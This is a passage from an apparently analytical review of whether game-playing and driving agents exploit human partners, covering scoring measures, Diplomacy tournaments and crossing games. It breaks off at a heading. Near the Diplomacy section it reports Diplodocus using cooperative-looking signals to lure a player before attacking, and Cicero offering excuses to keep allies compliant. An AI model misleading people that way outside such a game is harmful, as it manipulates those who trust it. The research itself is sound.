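Adding the two returns assumes that a point is worth the same to both players. In the concert game, the agent that insisted on Bach gained 2 points and the person lost 1, so the combined reward rose by 1. Multiplying all of the person's points by three does not change which concert they prefer or what they should do, but their loss becomes 3 and the combined reward falls by 1. The test for exploitation has the same result on either scale, because the agent still gains and the person still loses, but the results from the combined reward, S and T change with the scale.

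Researchers often rescale scores to make them comparable. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses results from a contest built on Melting Pot, in which a normalised score of 0 matches the worst baseline for a game and 1 matches the best. This puts different games on one scale. But if someone rescaled two players' returns this way and added them, the choice of baselines would determine how much each player's points counted towards the total.

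Some measures count moves, so they do not need a common scale for the two players' rewards. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in mixed-motive games, includes an exploitation rate, which measures how often an agent takes advantage of a cooperative move, for instance by defecting when the other player cooperates. But someone has to decide which moves are cooperative. This is unclear in the crossing game, because one player has to go for the pair to do well.

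### Pareto-optimality

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available outcome gives one player more without giving the other less. Applying this definition doesn't require a common scale for the two players' points, since we never weigh one player's points against the other's. In the crossing game, every arrangement in which exactly one player goes is Pareto-optimal, no matter which one.

At q = 0, the outcome is a pure transfer: the agent gets 100 points and the person gets 50, and nothing can raise the person's reward without lowering the agent's. Pareto-optimality therefore does not rule out exploitation, but checking for it does reveal waste. At q = 0.1, the agent averages 80 and the person 35. If the agent instead went first in 60% of rounds and gave way in the other 40%, with no crashes, it would still average 80, while the person would average 70, twice as much.

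A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. *M3-BENCH* reports how often agents produce one. By the pattern table, an agent that achieves a Pareto improvement over the baseline has not exploited anyone, even if it kept most of the gain.

Measures of equality have the opposite weakness, because they don't show whether both players did well or both did badly. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) looked at pairs of language models in a game where each could cooperate or defect. Payoffs were equal when both models cooperated and did well, and when both defected and did badly. They were unequal between these extremes, where one model took advantage of the other. In the crossing game, two players who always crash also get equal rewards.

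### The social value orientation angle

Psychologists use the term "social value orientation" for how much weight a person gives to somebody else's payoff relative to their own. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, turned it into an angle. (This is a different Murphy from the author of the reinforcement learning survey.) Participants divide points between themselves and another person in six items. In one item, for instance, they keep some amount x between 50 and 100, and the other person gets 150 − x. The angle is

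arctan[(mean given to the other − 50) / (mean kept − 50)].

A person who cares only about their own points scores within 8° of zero, and one who always gives the other person as much as possible scores about 61°. Murphy and colleagues classify people between about 22° and 57° as prosocial. Across their own measure and two older ones, an average of about 59% of participants were prosocial and 35% were individualistic.

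People's angles were stable from one week to the next, with a correlation of 0.915, but they predicted behaviour in a game less well. Among 100 people who then played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239. Kuhlman, Lay and colleagues report only moderate agreement between this measure and another popular one, in which people choose among prosocial, individualistic and competitive options. An angle is therefore a rough description of a person and depends on the test used.

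Designers of agents use the same idea to set what an agent is trained for. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) trains a vehicle to maximise

cos(φ) × own utility + sin(φ) × pedestrian's utility.

At φ = 0° the vehicle is purely self-interested, and at 90° it counts only the pedestrian's utility. In the crossing game, however, no angle makes an agent prefer taking turns. Below 45°, the agent does best by always going first, provided its partner yields, and above 45° by always giving way, provided its partner goes. At exactly 45°, it is indifferent between these outcomes and any mixture of them. The agent needs a separate preference for an equal split to favour turn-taking. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes a training method that combines weights on both players' rewards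 with a preference for fairness.

*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) also computes a "reward angle" from the rewards that players actually received. The angle depends on how the rewards are distributed but not on how large they are. For two players who take turns at the crossing, arctan(H/A) is 45°. For the agent that always goes, it is about 27° at q = 0, 24° at q = 0.1 and 7° at q = 0.3. The agent's policy is the same in all three cases, but it looks most selfish at q = 0.3, where it is losing. If both players crashed in every round, the ratio would be −100/−100 and the angle would again be 45°.

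The angle is more useful when measured from the baseline, much as Murphy and colleagues measure theirs from 50 points rather than zero. If the horizontal axis shows the change in the agent's return and the vertical axis shows the change in the person's, exploitation is the lower right quarter, between −90° and 0°, where the agent gains and the person loses. The pure transfer lies at −45°. At q = 0.1 the angle is about −83° because nearly all of the change is the person's loss. The distance from the origin gives the size of the change, which the angle leaves out.

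### Training for a gain over the baseline

A designer can build the baseline into training so that the agent earns credit only for making a person better off than they would have been anyway. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, by Gao, Liu and colleagues, did this in *Honor of Kings*, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base.

Gao and colleagues started with Wukong, an agent that had trained to win in teams made up only of agents. They asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. A high "most valuable player" score got the most votes, ahead of winning. The players also wanted to take part in team fights, to have highlights such as killing several opponents in quick succession, and to collect resources. The researchers combined these four personal goals into a human reward and chose the weights themselves. A highlight, for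 example, counted twice as much as an ordinary kill.

Training had two stages. In the first, Wukong's policy stayed frozen while it played alongside a fixed human proxy, and a neural network learned to predict, from any point in a match, how much more human reward the proxy would collect. In the second stage, Wukong's policy could change, and the human gain was the reward the proxy actually collected minus this predicted baseline.

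Another network learned to predict the typical positive gain in each situation, and the agent received a bonus for exceeding it. Suppose the baseline prediction is 6 and the human proxy collects 9, a gain of 3. If the typical positive gain is 2, the agent has exceeded it by 1. Gao and colleagues doubled this figure and added it to the agent's usual training signal for winning. Half of the training games had no human proxy, so that the agent would keep its ability to win.

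Gao and colleagues compared their method with simply adding the human reward to the agent's own. In 10,000 simulated games, the agent trained the simpler way helped the proxy with its personal goals but won far less often. It followed the proxy around for the whole match, apparently because that led to more fights and highlights. They blame credit assignment, since the agent earned reward for things the proxy would have achieved without help.

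That explanation may be incomplete. In this kind of training, subtracting a baseline prediction that depends only on the situation does not change, on average, which actions the training favours. The improvement may therefore come more from the special treatment of positive gains, or from less noisy estimates, than from the baseline itself.

The same 30 players then tested Wukong and the agent trained for human gain. Half of them ranked in the top 1% of players and half in the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, without knowing which type they had.

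| | Top 1%: Wukong | Top 1%: human gain | Top 30%: Wukong | Top 30%: human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Most-valuable-player score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation in fights | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |
| Overall preference (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

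With the agent trained for human gain, players in both groups did better on all four personal goals but won less often. If they split their matches evenly between the agents, each win rate is based on about 150 matches, and differences of four or five percentage points could be due to chance. But the win rate also fell slightly in the simulations, so training for human gain probably does lower it somewhat.

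The players preferred this agent even though they won less. That fits with *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), which found that a team's performance on its task may only weakly predict which AI teammates people like. However, the instructions told the players that their agent teammates would help them with their individual goals. Some of Wukong's low ratings may come from players not getting the help they were promised.

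In one match that Gao and colleagues describe, a player wanted to kill a monster for its resources. Wukong competed for the monster and took it, while the agent trained for human gain left it to the player. Wukong's behavior shifted a small gain from the person to an agent on the same team. The study cannot show whether Wukong exploited its teammates over whole matches, because it reports the people's scores and the team's wins but no separate return for the agents, and a win benefits both the person and the agents.

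The baseline was the previous agent, and no participant played with human teammates. The only comparison with human partners comes from the rating scale, on which a score of 3 for the gaming experience meant that it was close to playing with human teammates. The less skilled group gave Wukong 2.40 and the agent trained for human gain 4.01, and the more skilled group gave them 3.06 and 4.22. Participants were comparing the agents with human teammates they remembered, so the ratings don't measure how many points those teammates would have left them.

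## What happened when Diplomacy agents trained without human data met human-like players?

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which players need each other's help but only one can win. When DORA, an agent trained without human data, played against six copies of a program built from human games, it scored somewhat less than an equal share. When one copy of that program played against six DORAs, the program scored almost nothing. Both tests used the program in place of people, but DORA later played 50 games against real people.

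### The game and its scoring

In Diplomacy, seven players each start with three or four units (armies and fleets) on a map of 75 provinces. Thirty-four provinces are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army across water, or support another unit. All units are equally strong, so support decides most fights. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which France and Germany both order a unit into Burgundy, and neither gets in. If a second French unit in Marseilles supports the move, France has two units against one and takes the province. But Italy can cut that support by attacking Marseilles, and then neither France nor Germany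 gets in.

In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, so they signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking. Support for a move works only if it names the exact move the other player makes, so allies have to arrive at the same plan without discussing it.

An outright winner scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. For draws, most of the studies below use sum-of-squares scoring:

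score of player i = Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

Here Cᵢ is the number of supply centres that player i holds. Players who finish with 12, 10, 6, 4, 2, 0 and 0 centres score about 48%, 33%, 12%, 5%, 1%, 0% and 0%. The seven scores always add up to 1, so games differ only in how that total is divided. The same is true of the other common rule, which splits a draw equally among the survivors. An equal share is 1/7, or 14.3%, and if one agent scores A, the other six players average (1 − A)/6.

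Although the total is fixed in Diplomacy, two neighbours who cooperate can both gain at the expense of the other five players, so any two players have mixed motives, unlike in chess. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games also fails, because a player who gains nothing by changing strategy can still change it in a way that hurts the agent and benefits a third player.

### How DORA learned

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) started DORA from two untrained neural networks. One learns to estimate each player's final score from the position on the board. The other proposes plausible actions, because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a single turn.

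On each turn of a self-play game, the program samples 250 proposals for each player and keeps the 50 most probable. It treats the turn as a small game of its own, in which the payoffs are the estimated scores of the positions that could follow. It then approximates an equilibrium of this small game by replaying the turn many times and shifting each player towards the actions that would have done better. All seven seats play their parts of that equilibrium, apart from some random exploration. Finally, the program adjusts its estimate V(s) for the current position s towards

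Σ σ(a) V(f(s, a))

where a is one combination of the seven players' actions, σ(a) is its probability in the equilibrium, and f(s, a) is the position it leads to. (This leaves out the reward at the end of the game and the discounting of later rewards.) The proposal network learns to suggest the actions that the equilibrium used.

A network that starts without human data may never propose a crucial move. In one position from the two-player version of the game, Austria had only two actions that would dislodge a French army, and random sampling had about a one in a million chance of finding either. DORA therefore also modifies promising actions by giving new orders to a few neighbouring units, and keeps a modified action if it does better against the current equilibrium.

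The method worked against people when there were only two players. In France vs Austria, which uses the same map and rules, DORA averaged 87% ± 6% over 26 games against five highly ranked players. (Every ± in this section is one standard error.) The map and the huge number of actions are therefore unlikely to explain DORA's trouble in the seven-player game, although the seven-player version used a smaller network.

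### One against six

Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA with two programs built from human data. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained the first, DipNet, to imitate moves from more than 150,000 human games in *No Press Diplomacy*. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the second, SearchBot, in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. SearchBot also starts from an imitation of human play, but before each move it searches for an equilibrium of the current turn, assuming everyone will play like the imitation afterwards. It averaged 26.6% ± 3.2% in 116 anonymous online games with people, so it is much stronger than the average person it stands in for.

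The last column of the table follows from the fixed total.

| Lone player | Six copies of | Lone player's score | Average of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4% | 16.5% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5% | 14.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% ± 0.0% | 16.7% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% ± 2.2% | 12.9% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% ± 1.0% | 15.4% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% ± 0.7% | 16.1% |

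A lone SearchBot among six DORAs scored below an equal share, and so did a lone DORA among six SearchBots. If one agent were simply stronger, it should have done well against six copies of the other. Mismatched conventions would produce this result, because six copies of one program follow the same conventions about whom to support and whom to attack, and the outsider does not.

The two runs of DORA differed only in their random seed, yet each did badly among copies of the other. The first run scored lower among copies of the second than among SearchBots, so the mismatch is not specific to human play.

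Playing strength also affects these scores. DORA scored well above an equal share against six copies of DipNet, the weaker of the two human-data programs. But SearchBot scored 49.4% ± 2.6% against the same opponents, more than twice DORA's score. A lone player can also do badly against six strong programs that learned from people. Gray and colleagues invited the top two finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play against six copies of SearchBot, and these experts averaged 5.7% over 35 games. SearchBot's 1.1% against six copies of DORA may therefore reflect DORA's strength as well as its unfamiliar conventions.

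The two main tests lead to opposite conclusions about exploitation. When one SearchBot plays six DORAs, it scores about 13 points below an equal share, and each DORA scores about 2 points above it. When one DORA plays six SearchBots, it scores about 3 points below an equal share, and each SearchBot scores about half a point above it. DORA's policy is the same in both tests, but a researcher who looked only for a drop in the human-like SearchBots' reward would have found no problem in the second, even though DORA fitted in badly with them.

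These tests report both sides' returns for agents trained by self-play, but the "human" players were models. Testing one agent against six copies of another program is still common. *DipLLM* (2025), for example, reports how a language-model agent performs against six copies of Cicero, a later Diplomacy program.

### Self-play that started from human games

Earlier researchers had used self-play in Diplomacy, but they started from human data. Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet further through self-play, then ran 1,000 games of each of two matchups between the new version and the original. When one self-play version played against six originals, it won outright in 14.0% of games. The original won 6.2% of its games against six self-play versions and lost all its supply centres in 52.1%.

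Self-play had also changed how the agent cooperated. The share of its support orders that went to another player's units rose from 7.4% to 9.1%, but only 5.3% of those orders made the difference between success and failure, down from 10.2%.

Anthony and colleagues repeatedly trained agents to respond to earlier versions of themselves. Training started from a policy that imitated human play, and this policy continued to supply half of the candidate moves. A lone agent trained with their strongest method scored 19.4% against six copies of DipNet, while a lone DipNet scored 0.8% against six of these agents. DORA's results showed a similar asymmetry, but here the lone self-play agent scored more than an equal share.

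Starting with human data does not keep an agent close to human play, however. In the 2021 study, Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started from human games and used the human-imitation model to propose moves throughout training. As it trained against itself, its score against six human-like SearchBots fell from 36.3% ± 2.4% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% ± 2.3% after 300,000.

### A penalty for departing from human play

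Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, put human play into the objective itself. Let π(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a, Q(a) the expected score from that action, and τ(a) the probability that a model trained to imitate people would take it. The agent chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π‖τ)

The first term is the agent's expected score. The second is a penalty with weight λ, where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

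D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]

The divergence measures how much more probable the agent's actions are under its own policy than under the human model, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over the actions the agent takes. It is zero if the two policies are identical and large if the agent often does things that people almost never do.

To find the best policy, add a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

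Q(a) − λ[log π(a) − log τ(a) + 1] − μ = 0

Since λ and μ are the same for every action, this rearranges to

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

The agent starts from the human probabilities and shifts them towards actions with higher expected scores. Suppose people choose an ordinary move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the unusual move has an expected score 0.1 higher.

| Weight λ | Ordinary move | Unusual move |
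|---|---|---|
| Approaching infinity | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 99.96% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 100% |

When the penalty's weight is near zero, the agent ignores people and takes the highest-scoring action, but when the weight is very large it imitates them. If two actions are equally good, their scores cancel and the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as people do, whatever the weight. The penalty can therefore decide between conventions that score equally, such as the two priority rules in the crossing game. Cornelisse and colleagues used a similar penalty for their slower drivers.

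In Diplomacy, Q(a) depends on what the other six players do, and their choices depend on the agent. The search therefore applies the formula to all seven players repeatedly, updating the expected scores each time. Jacob and colleagues found that the resulting policy predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and played much better.

Diplodocus, which Bakhtin and colleagues built in 2022, combines this search with self-play, starting from networks trained on about 46,000 human games. To predict what the players will do, it draws each player's λ from a range, so that some stay close to human habits and others play more for points. But after the first turn, it chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001. At that weight, an advantage of 0.001 in expected score multiplies a move's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Diplodocus is therefore largely free to depart from human play,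 even though it expects other players to behave like people. It picks something close to the best reply among the moves its network proposes.

### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. The participants knew that one player was a program but not which one, and their hourly wage did not depend on their results.

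Four agents played 50 games each. Two were versions of Diplodocus that differed in the weights used in training. The third, BRBot, was trained to play the best response it could find to an imitation of human play. The fourth was a version of DORA, retrained again without human data. The ranks cover the 43 people and agents who played at least five games, and are based on Elo rating, which adjusts for the strength of opponents. The people's averages are calculated from the agents' scores.

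| Agent | Agent's score | Average of the six people | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 12.2% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 12.3% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 12.8% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 14.5% | 32 |

DORA, which was trained through self-play, played real people in the tournament, and the results include both sides' returns. Its score was within half a standard error of an equal share, so the result does not show that it did worse than an average player. But it scored 14 points lower than Diplodocus-High, with a standard error of about 5.

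Three Diplomacy experts reviewed a sample of each agent's games without knowing which agent was which. One thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do. Another said it started fights without seeking the support it needed to win them. The third said it attacked too many players at once and turned them against it. These comments are consistent with a mismatch in conventions. But the experts also criticised DORA's openings, defence and avoidable blunders, so some of the gap probably comes from weak play.

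Diplodocus's advantage over BRBot is well within the margin of error, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it beats the best human players. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned.

People scored least with the agents that fitted in best with them, and most with DORA, because the total score is fixed and an agent that does better among people leaves less for them. In this game, a low human reward is therefore a sign that the agent played well, and can't be used to judge whether it is incompatible with people. All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, but one added that they would love to have DORA on the board because it would raise their own chances of an outright win.

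### Winning at people's cost

Diplodocus-High scored about 12.7 percentage points above an equal share, and the six people scored about 2.1 points below it on average. This meets the definition of exploitation, but such losses show only who played better, as they do in chess. Any strong player's result would meet the same definition. One person in the tournament averaged 25% over 13 games, which also left less for everyone else.

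The KL penalty also would not prevent exploitation in a game where both sides could do well, because it gives no weight to the other players' scores.

Knowing human conventions can even help an agent win at someone's expense. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, on a game he played against Diplodocus. The agent moved into one of his home supply centres, which players would usually take as an act of war. It then repeatedly supported his units for no tactical purpose, which he read as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

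This is one player's account of one game. Diplodocus may not have been planning the attack when it gave the support, since it recalculates its moves every turn, and one of the expert reviewers noticed that Diplodocus-Low also seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn. Either way, the signals worked on Zijlstra because they looked like a human offer of alliance.

Cicero, which plays the version of the game with messages, used human conventions similarly. According to Zijlstra, it generally did not lie about its plans, but it stopped writing to players it was about to attack. After annoying an ally with a move, it would often apologise for not having seen their message in time, presumably because people in its training data wrote this after a silence. The ally would often accept the excuse and keep cooperating, while Cicero kept the better position. However, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues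 (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people and concluded that it consistently outplayed them through strategy but had trouble with deception and persuasion.

Some people may also gain from an agent like Diplodocus even though the total score is fixed. If the agent scores 27% and its closest ally scores 20%, the other five players average 10.6%. The ally does better than an equal share, although the six people lose as a group. An average over all six would not show this. To test whether allies gain, a researcher would have to compare people who allied with the agent to people who allied with a similarly strong human.

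## Do agents take priority from people in crossing and driving games?

Yang and colleagues tested four agents in a crossing game with live human partners. One agent scored more than people usually do against each other, and its partners scored less than people usually do. That fits the definition of exploitation, but the agent had not trained by self-play. Agents that did learn to drive by self-play squeeze through narrow gaps and arrive early. Studies have tested those agents only with other programs and recorded traffic, so they don't measure what a human partner would lose.

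### The pedestrian and vehicle game

The pedestrian and the vehicle move along straight paths that cross at a right angle. Each player can speed up, slow down or hold a steady speed. The vehicle moves twice as fast but has twice as far to go, so two players who behave alike reach the crossing at about the same time. A game lasts about six seconds.

Players start with 50 points, the first to cross gets another 50, and a crash leaves the vehicle with −100 and the pedestrian with −150. Players lose 16.7 points for each second they spend speeding up or slowing down, up to a limit of 50. A pair can earn at most 150 points together, and only if neither player changes speed and they don't crash. If both players lose all their starting points to speed changes but avoid a crash, the pair gets 50.

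Ninety-six people played in groups of three. In each round, two of them played each other and the third played a rule-based program, and nobody knew which partner they had. In the 3,456 games between people, participants averaged 41.5 points each per game, or 83 per pair, a little over half the maximum.

Yang and colleagues sorted these games by combined score to see what set the highest-scoring ones apart. In those games, it was clear early who would cross first. One player, often the one with the starting advantage, went ahead while the other gave way.

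To track who was pressing ahead, they gave each player an angle, adapted from social value orientation:

θ = arctan(r_other / r_own)

Here r_other grows with the other player's average speed so far. The term r_own grows with the player's own average speed and with how far their current speed exceeds the human average. An angle near 0° is supposed to indicate selfishness and one near 90° altruism. In the best games, the two players' angles soon added up to about 90°.

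But this sum measures speed, not concern for the other player's points. Multiplying the tangents of the two angles cancels the average speeds and leaves the current ones. The sum is therefore below 90° exactly when the two players' current speeds, taken together, are above the human average. Two people who agree on who goes first and both hurry through the crossing would also get a sum below 90°.

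### Four agents with live partners

The four agents came from one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given four different prompts. A plain prompt explained the game and told the model to maximise its own score. A prediction prompt also asked it to predict the other player's movement over the next second before choosing a speed. A cautious prompt told it to fear a crash more than it wanted to get across. A norm prompt described the features of the best human games and told the model to balance them. The language model was too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained a small network to copy its decisions under each prompt.

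Twenty-four new participants each played 18 games with every agent, half as the pedestrian and half as the vehicle. The researchers told them that the pairing worked as in the earlier experiment, but every partner was an agent. People therefore had similar beliefs about their partners in both experiments, so differences in their scores should come mainly from how the partners played.

Yang and colleagues report most of the results as ratios. The table converts these into points using the human average of 41.5, so the figures are approximate. Brackets show the change from a game between two people.

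| Person's partner | Partner's score | Person's score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.5 | 41.5 | 83 |
| Plain agent | 21 (−21) | 9 (−32) | 30 (−53) |
| Prediction agent | 47 (+6) | 31 (−10) | 79 (−4) |
| Cautious agent | 46 (+5) | 60 (+18) | 106 (+23) |
| Norm agent | 51 (+10) | 68 (+26) | 119 (+36) |

The participants' individual scores are a check on this conversion. They average 42 points over all four agents, as do the four human scores in the table.

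On these figures, the prediction agent exploited its partners, gaining about 6 points a game while they lost about 10. The combined reward fell by only about 5%, so a researcher who looked at nothing else would have thought the pair did nearly as well as two people.

One reason for the transfer may be that the agent left its partners to adjust their speed. Yang and colleagues tested the language model on replayed situations in which people had sped up, slowed down and held their speed equally often. Under the prediction prompt, the model held its speed in 70% of them. Holding speed carries no penalty, while a partner who brakes to avoid a crash loses reward for every second of braking and probably also crosses after the agent.

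This can't be the whole explanation, because the model held its speed almost as often with the plain prompt, yet the plain agent lost points. A pair that doesn't crash earns at least 50 points, so an average of 30 means at least one game in 15 ended in a crash. People lost three times as much with the plain agent as with the prediction agent, but the plain agent did not exploit them, because its own score halved.

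The evidence of exploitation is also not very strong. Each agent played 432 games and loses at least 100 points in a crash, so a gain of 6 points per game could be due to chance. The comparison is also between different groups of people, although they were similar in age.

People did best with the norm agent. They gained more than the agent did, probably because they crossed first more often. Part of the improvement came from a low starting point, since people scored only 83 points with each other, well below 150. The live results also combine the two roles. The norm prompt told the model to be more assertive as the vehicle and more yielding as the pedestrian, so people may have gained less as pedestrians than as drivers.

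These tests paired agents with real people and recorded both players' scores, but the agents were not trained through self-play. They did play copies of themselves in a later test, where those whose prompts left out the rule about starting advantages scored lower, because two identical players need some difference between them to decide who goes.

### Training on the task score

Yang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two agents for the same game. One is the task-only agent, whose high score and low combined score were described earlier as possible exploitation. The other was also rewarded for considerate play. A separate network, trained on the human games, predicted the probability of each outcome. These predictions gave both agents an expected score to improve at every step.

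| Reward or penalty | Task-only agent | Agent with social terms |
|---|---|---|
| Own final score, per point | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Progress along the path | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Rise in own expected score, per 100 points | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Penalty for speeding up or slowing down | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Penalty for switching between actions | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Penalty for predicted crash probability | 0.015 | 0.030 |
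| Rise in the pair's expected score, per 100 points | none | 0.010 |
| Penalty for prolonged uncertainty about the outcome | none | 0.010 |
| Penalty for an angle sum away from 90° | none | 0.020 |

The agents differed in estimated crash probability, as noted earlier (0.15 against 0.05), and in average angle sum at the end of training (75° for the task-only agent and 90° for the agent with social terms). In the round-robin among ten policies, the agent with social terms had the highest individual score and the highest combined score. The task-only agent did especially badly against aggressive partners. When it drove the vehicle against the plain language-model agent, both agents scored close to zero.

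Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the social terms, but the agent with those terms also had twice the penalty for crash risk and a smaller reward for progress. Either change alone could have made it more careful. Training also penalised it directly for an angle sum that differed from 90°, so reaching 90° shows only that the penalty worked.

Both versions gave almost no weight to the partner's points. For the agent with social terms, the term for the pair's expected score adds up over a whole game to about 0.0001 per point for the partner, compared with 0.02 for each of the agent's own points, a ratio of about 200. This agent's better results must have come mostly from the other terms, which reward careful, predictable play.

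The task-only agent is also a poor guide to what self-play would produce. Its network started as a copy of one that imitated human players. It then made 256,000 decisions against a pool of frozen models, some of which imitated people while others imitated the language model. A frozen partner that tends to give way will keep doing so however often the agent takes advantage of it. In self-play, an agent that learned to push ahead would meet copies that had learned to do the same, and some of them would have to learn to yield.

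### Self-play drivers in recorded traffic

Cornelisse and colleagues did use self-play. They trained one version of their driver without human data. The other, slower version had a KL penalty for departing from an "anchor", the model built from 30 minutes of human driving. They tested both versions in 10,000 nine-second scenes of real traffic that neither had trained on.

In the self-play test, copies of the agent drive all the vehicles. In the human-replay test, the agent drives one car while everyone else repeats movements recorded by a sensor-equipped car. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other vehicle is in front of the agent and the agent is moving towards it.

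| | Self-play alone | Self-play with human anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with copies | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Collisions with recorded traffic | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| At-fault collisions with recorded traffic | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Left the road (recorded traffic) | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal without either (recorded traffic) | 96.7% | 96.8% |

The agent trained without human data collided more often with recorded traffic than with copies of itself, as expected of a policy that is incompatible with humans. Anchoring the agent to human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds and made them less violent. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from about 23% to 2%.

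Cornelisse and colleagues describe the agents trained without human data as rather aggressive. In one recorded scene, one of these agents drives through narrow gaps between other vehicles, while the anchored agent waits for them to pass. The unanchored agents also swerved around recorded cars and drove very fast. On average, these agents were 13.3 metres from the human driver's position along the route but only 2.4 metres to the side of it, so they mostly took the same route as the human driver, but sooner.

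The reward explains some of the hurry. Agents took an average of 38 steps to reach the goal without the anchor and 64 with it. Rewards lost 1% of their value with each step, so reaching the goal was worth 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. The penalty for a crash was up to 1, so an agent should accept an extra crash risk of about 10% to arrive 26 steps sooner.

Training on more varied scenes also made these agents safer, preventing most of their collisions with recorded traffic whether or not they had human data. Cornelisse and colleagues tested them on the 200 scenes where the recorded paths crossed most often. Agents trained on only ten scenes caused collisions in 46% of these tests without human data and 35% with the 30-minute anchor. After training on 50,000 scenes, the figures were 4.9% and 2.6%.

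### What a recording can stand in for

A recorded driver cannot react to the agent. If the agent pulls out in front of a driver who kept going in the recording, the cars collide. A live driver would often brake, and the agent would get through first at that driver's expense. Replay can therefore turn what would have been exploitation into a crash, in which the agent loses too.

The opposite error is also possible. If the recorded driver happened to stop, the agent can go through without appearing to disadvantage anyone, although a live driver might have wanted to go then.

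A recorded driver also has no return, so the test for exploitation cannot be applied without a value for H, the human's return. A higher at-fault collision rate is still evidence that a policy departs from what human drivers expect.

Some of the collisions reflect the limits of the recording. Excluding at-fault collisions, the rate is 0.6% for the agent without the anchor and 1.3% for the agent with it. The margins of error are wide, but this difference is what we would expect if the slower, more patient agent is hit from behind more often by recorded cars that cannot brake for it.

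The two versions have closer at-fault rates when the traffic can react. Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the test on the 200 busiest scenes with traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple program that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. The at-fault rate was 3.8% without human data and 2.8% with the 30-minute anchor, a gap of 1 percentage point, compared with 2.3 in the original test. The program reacts much more crudely than a person, so the gap with live drivers could be different.

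In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) compare more kinds of traffic. Their score, from 0 to 100, is zero for any drive in which the agent causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. In 1,000 difficult scenes, a self-play driver averaged 59.5 in traffic controlled by a self-play policy and 38.8 in recorded traffic. They conclude that self-play agents overfit to their training partners.

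That 35% drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because two rule-based planners, which had no training partners to overfit to, lost 29% and 41% of their scores after the same change of traffic. The exception was a planner trained to imitate recorded drivers, which scored somewhat higher in recorded traffic. But the self-play driver also fell to 48.5 when this imitation model controlled the traffic, which then reacted to other cars as recorded traffic does not, so unfamiliar partners probably explain some of its difficulty.

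*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests traffic models. When the car under test left its recorded path, replayed traffic had many collisions with it. All the learned models substantially reduced these collisions, though more lifelike models did not always react better. The imitation models still had trouble because a car that leaves its recorded path creates situations unlike those in their training data.

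Yang and colleagues handled the problem by keeping replays short. Before the live games, they tested five language models against recorded players in 6,924 situations. They stopped each test after two seconds because the recording becomes less realistic the longer the model's play differs from the original. These tests also include no human reward, only the predicted probability of a crash and of crossing first. The cautious prompt looked too timid by those measures, but with live partners it produced the second-highest combined score, and people earned about 18 points more with it than with each other.

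### Priority among copies

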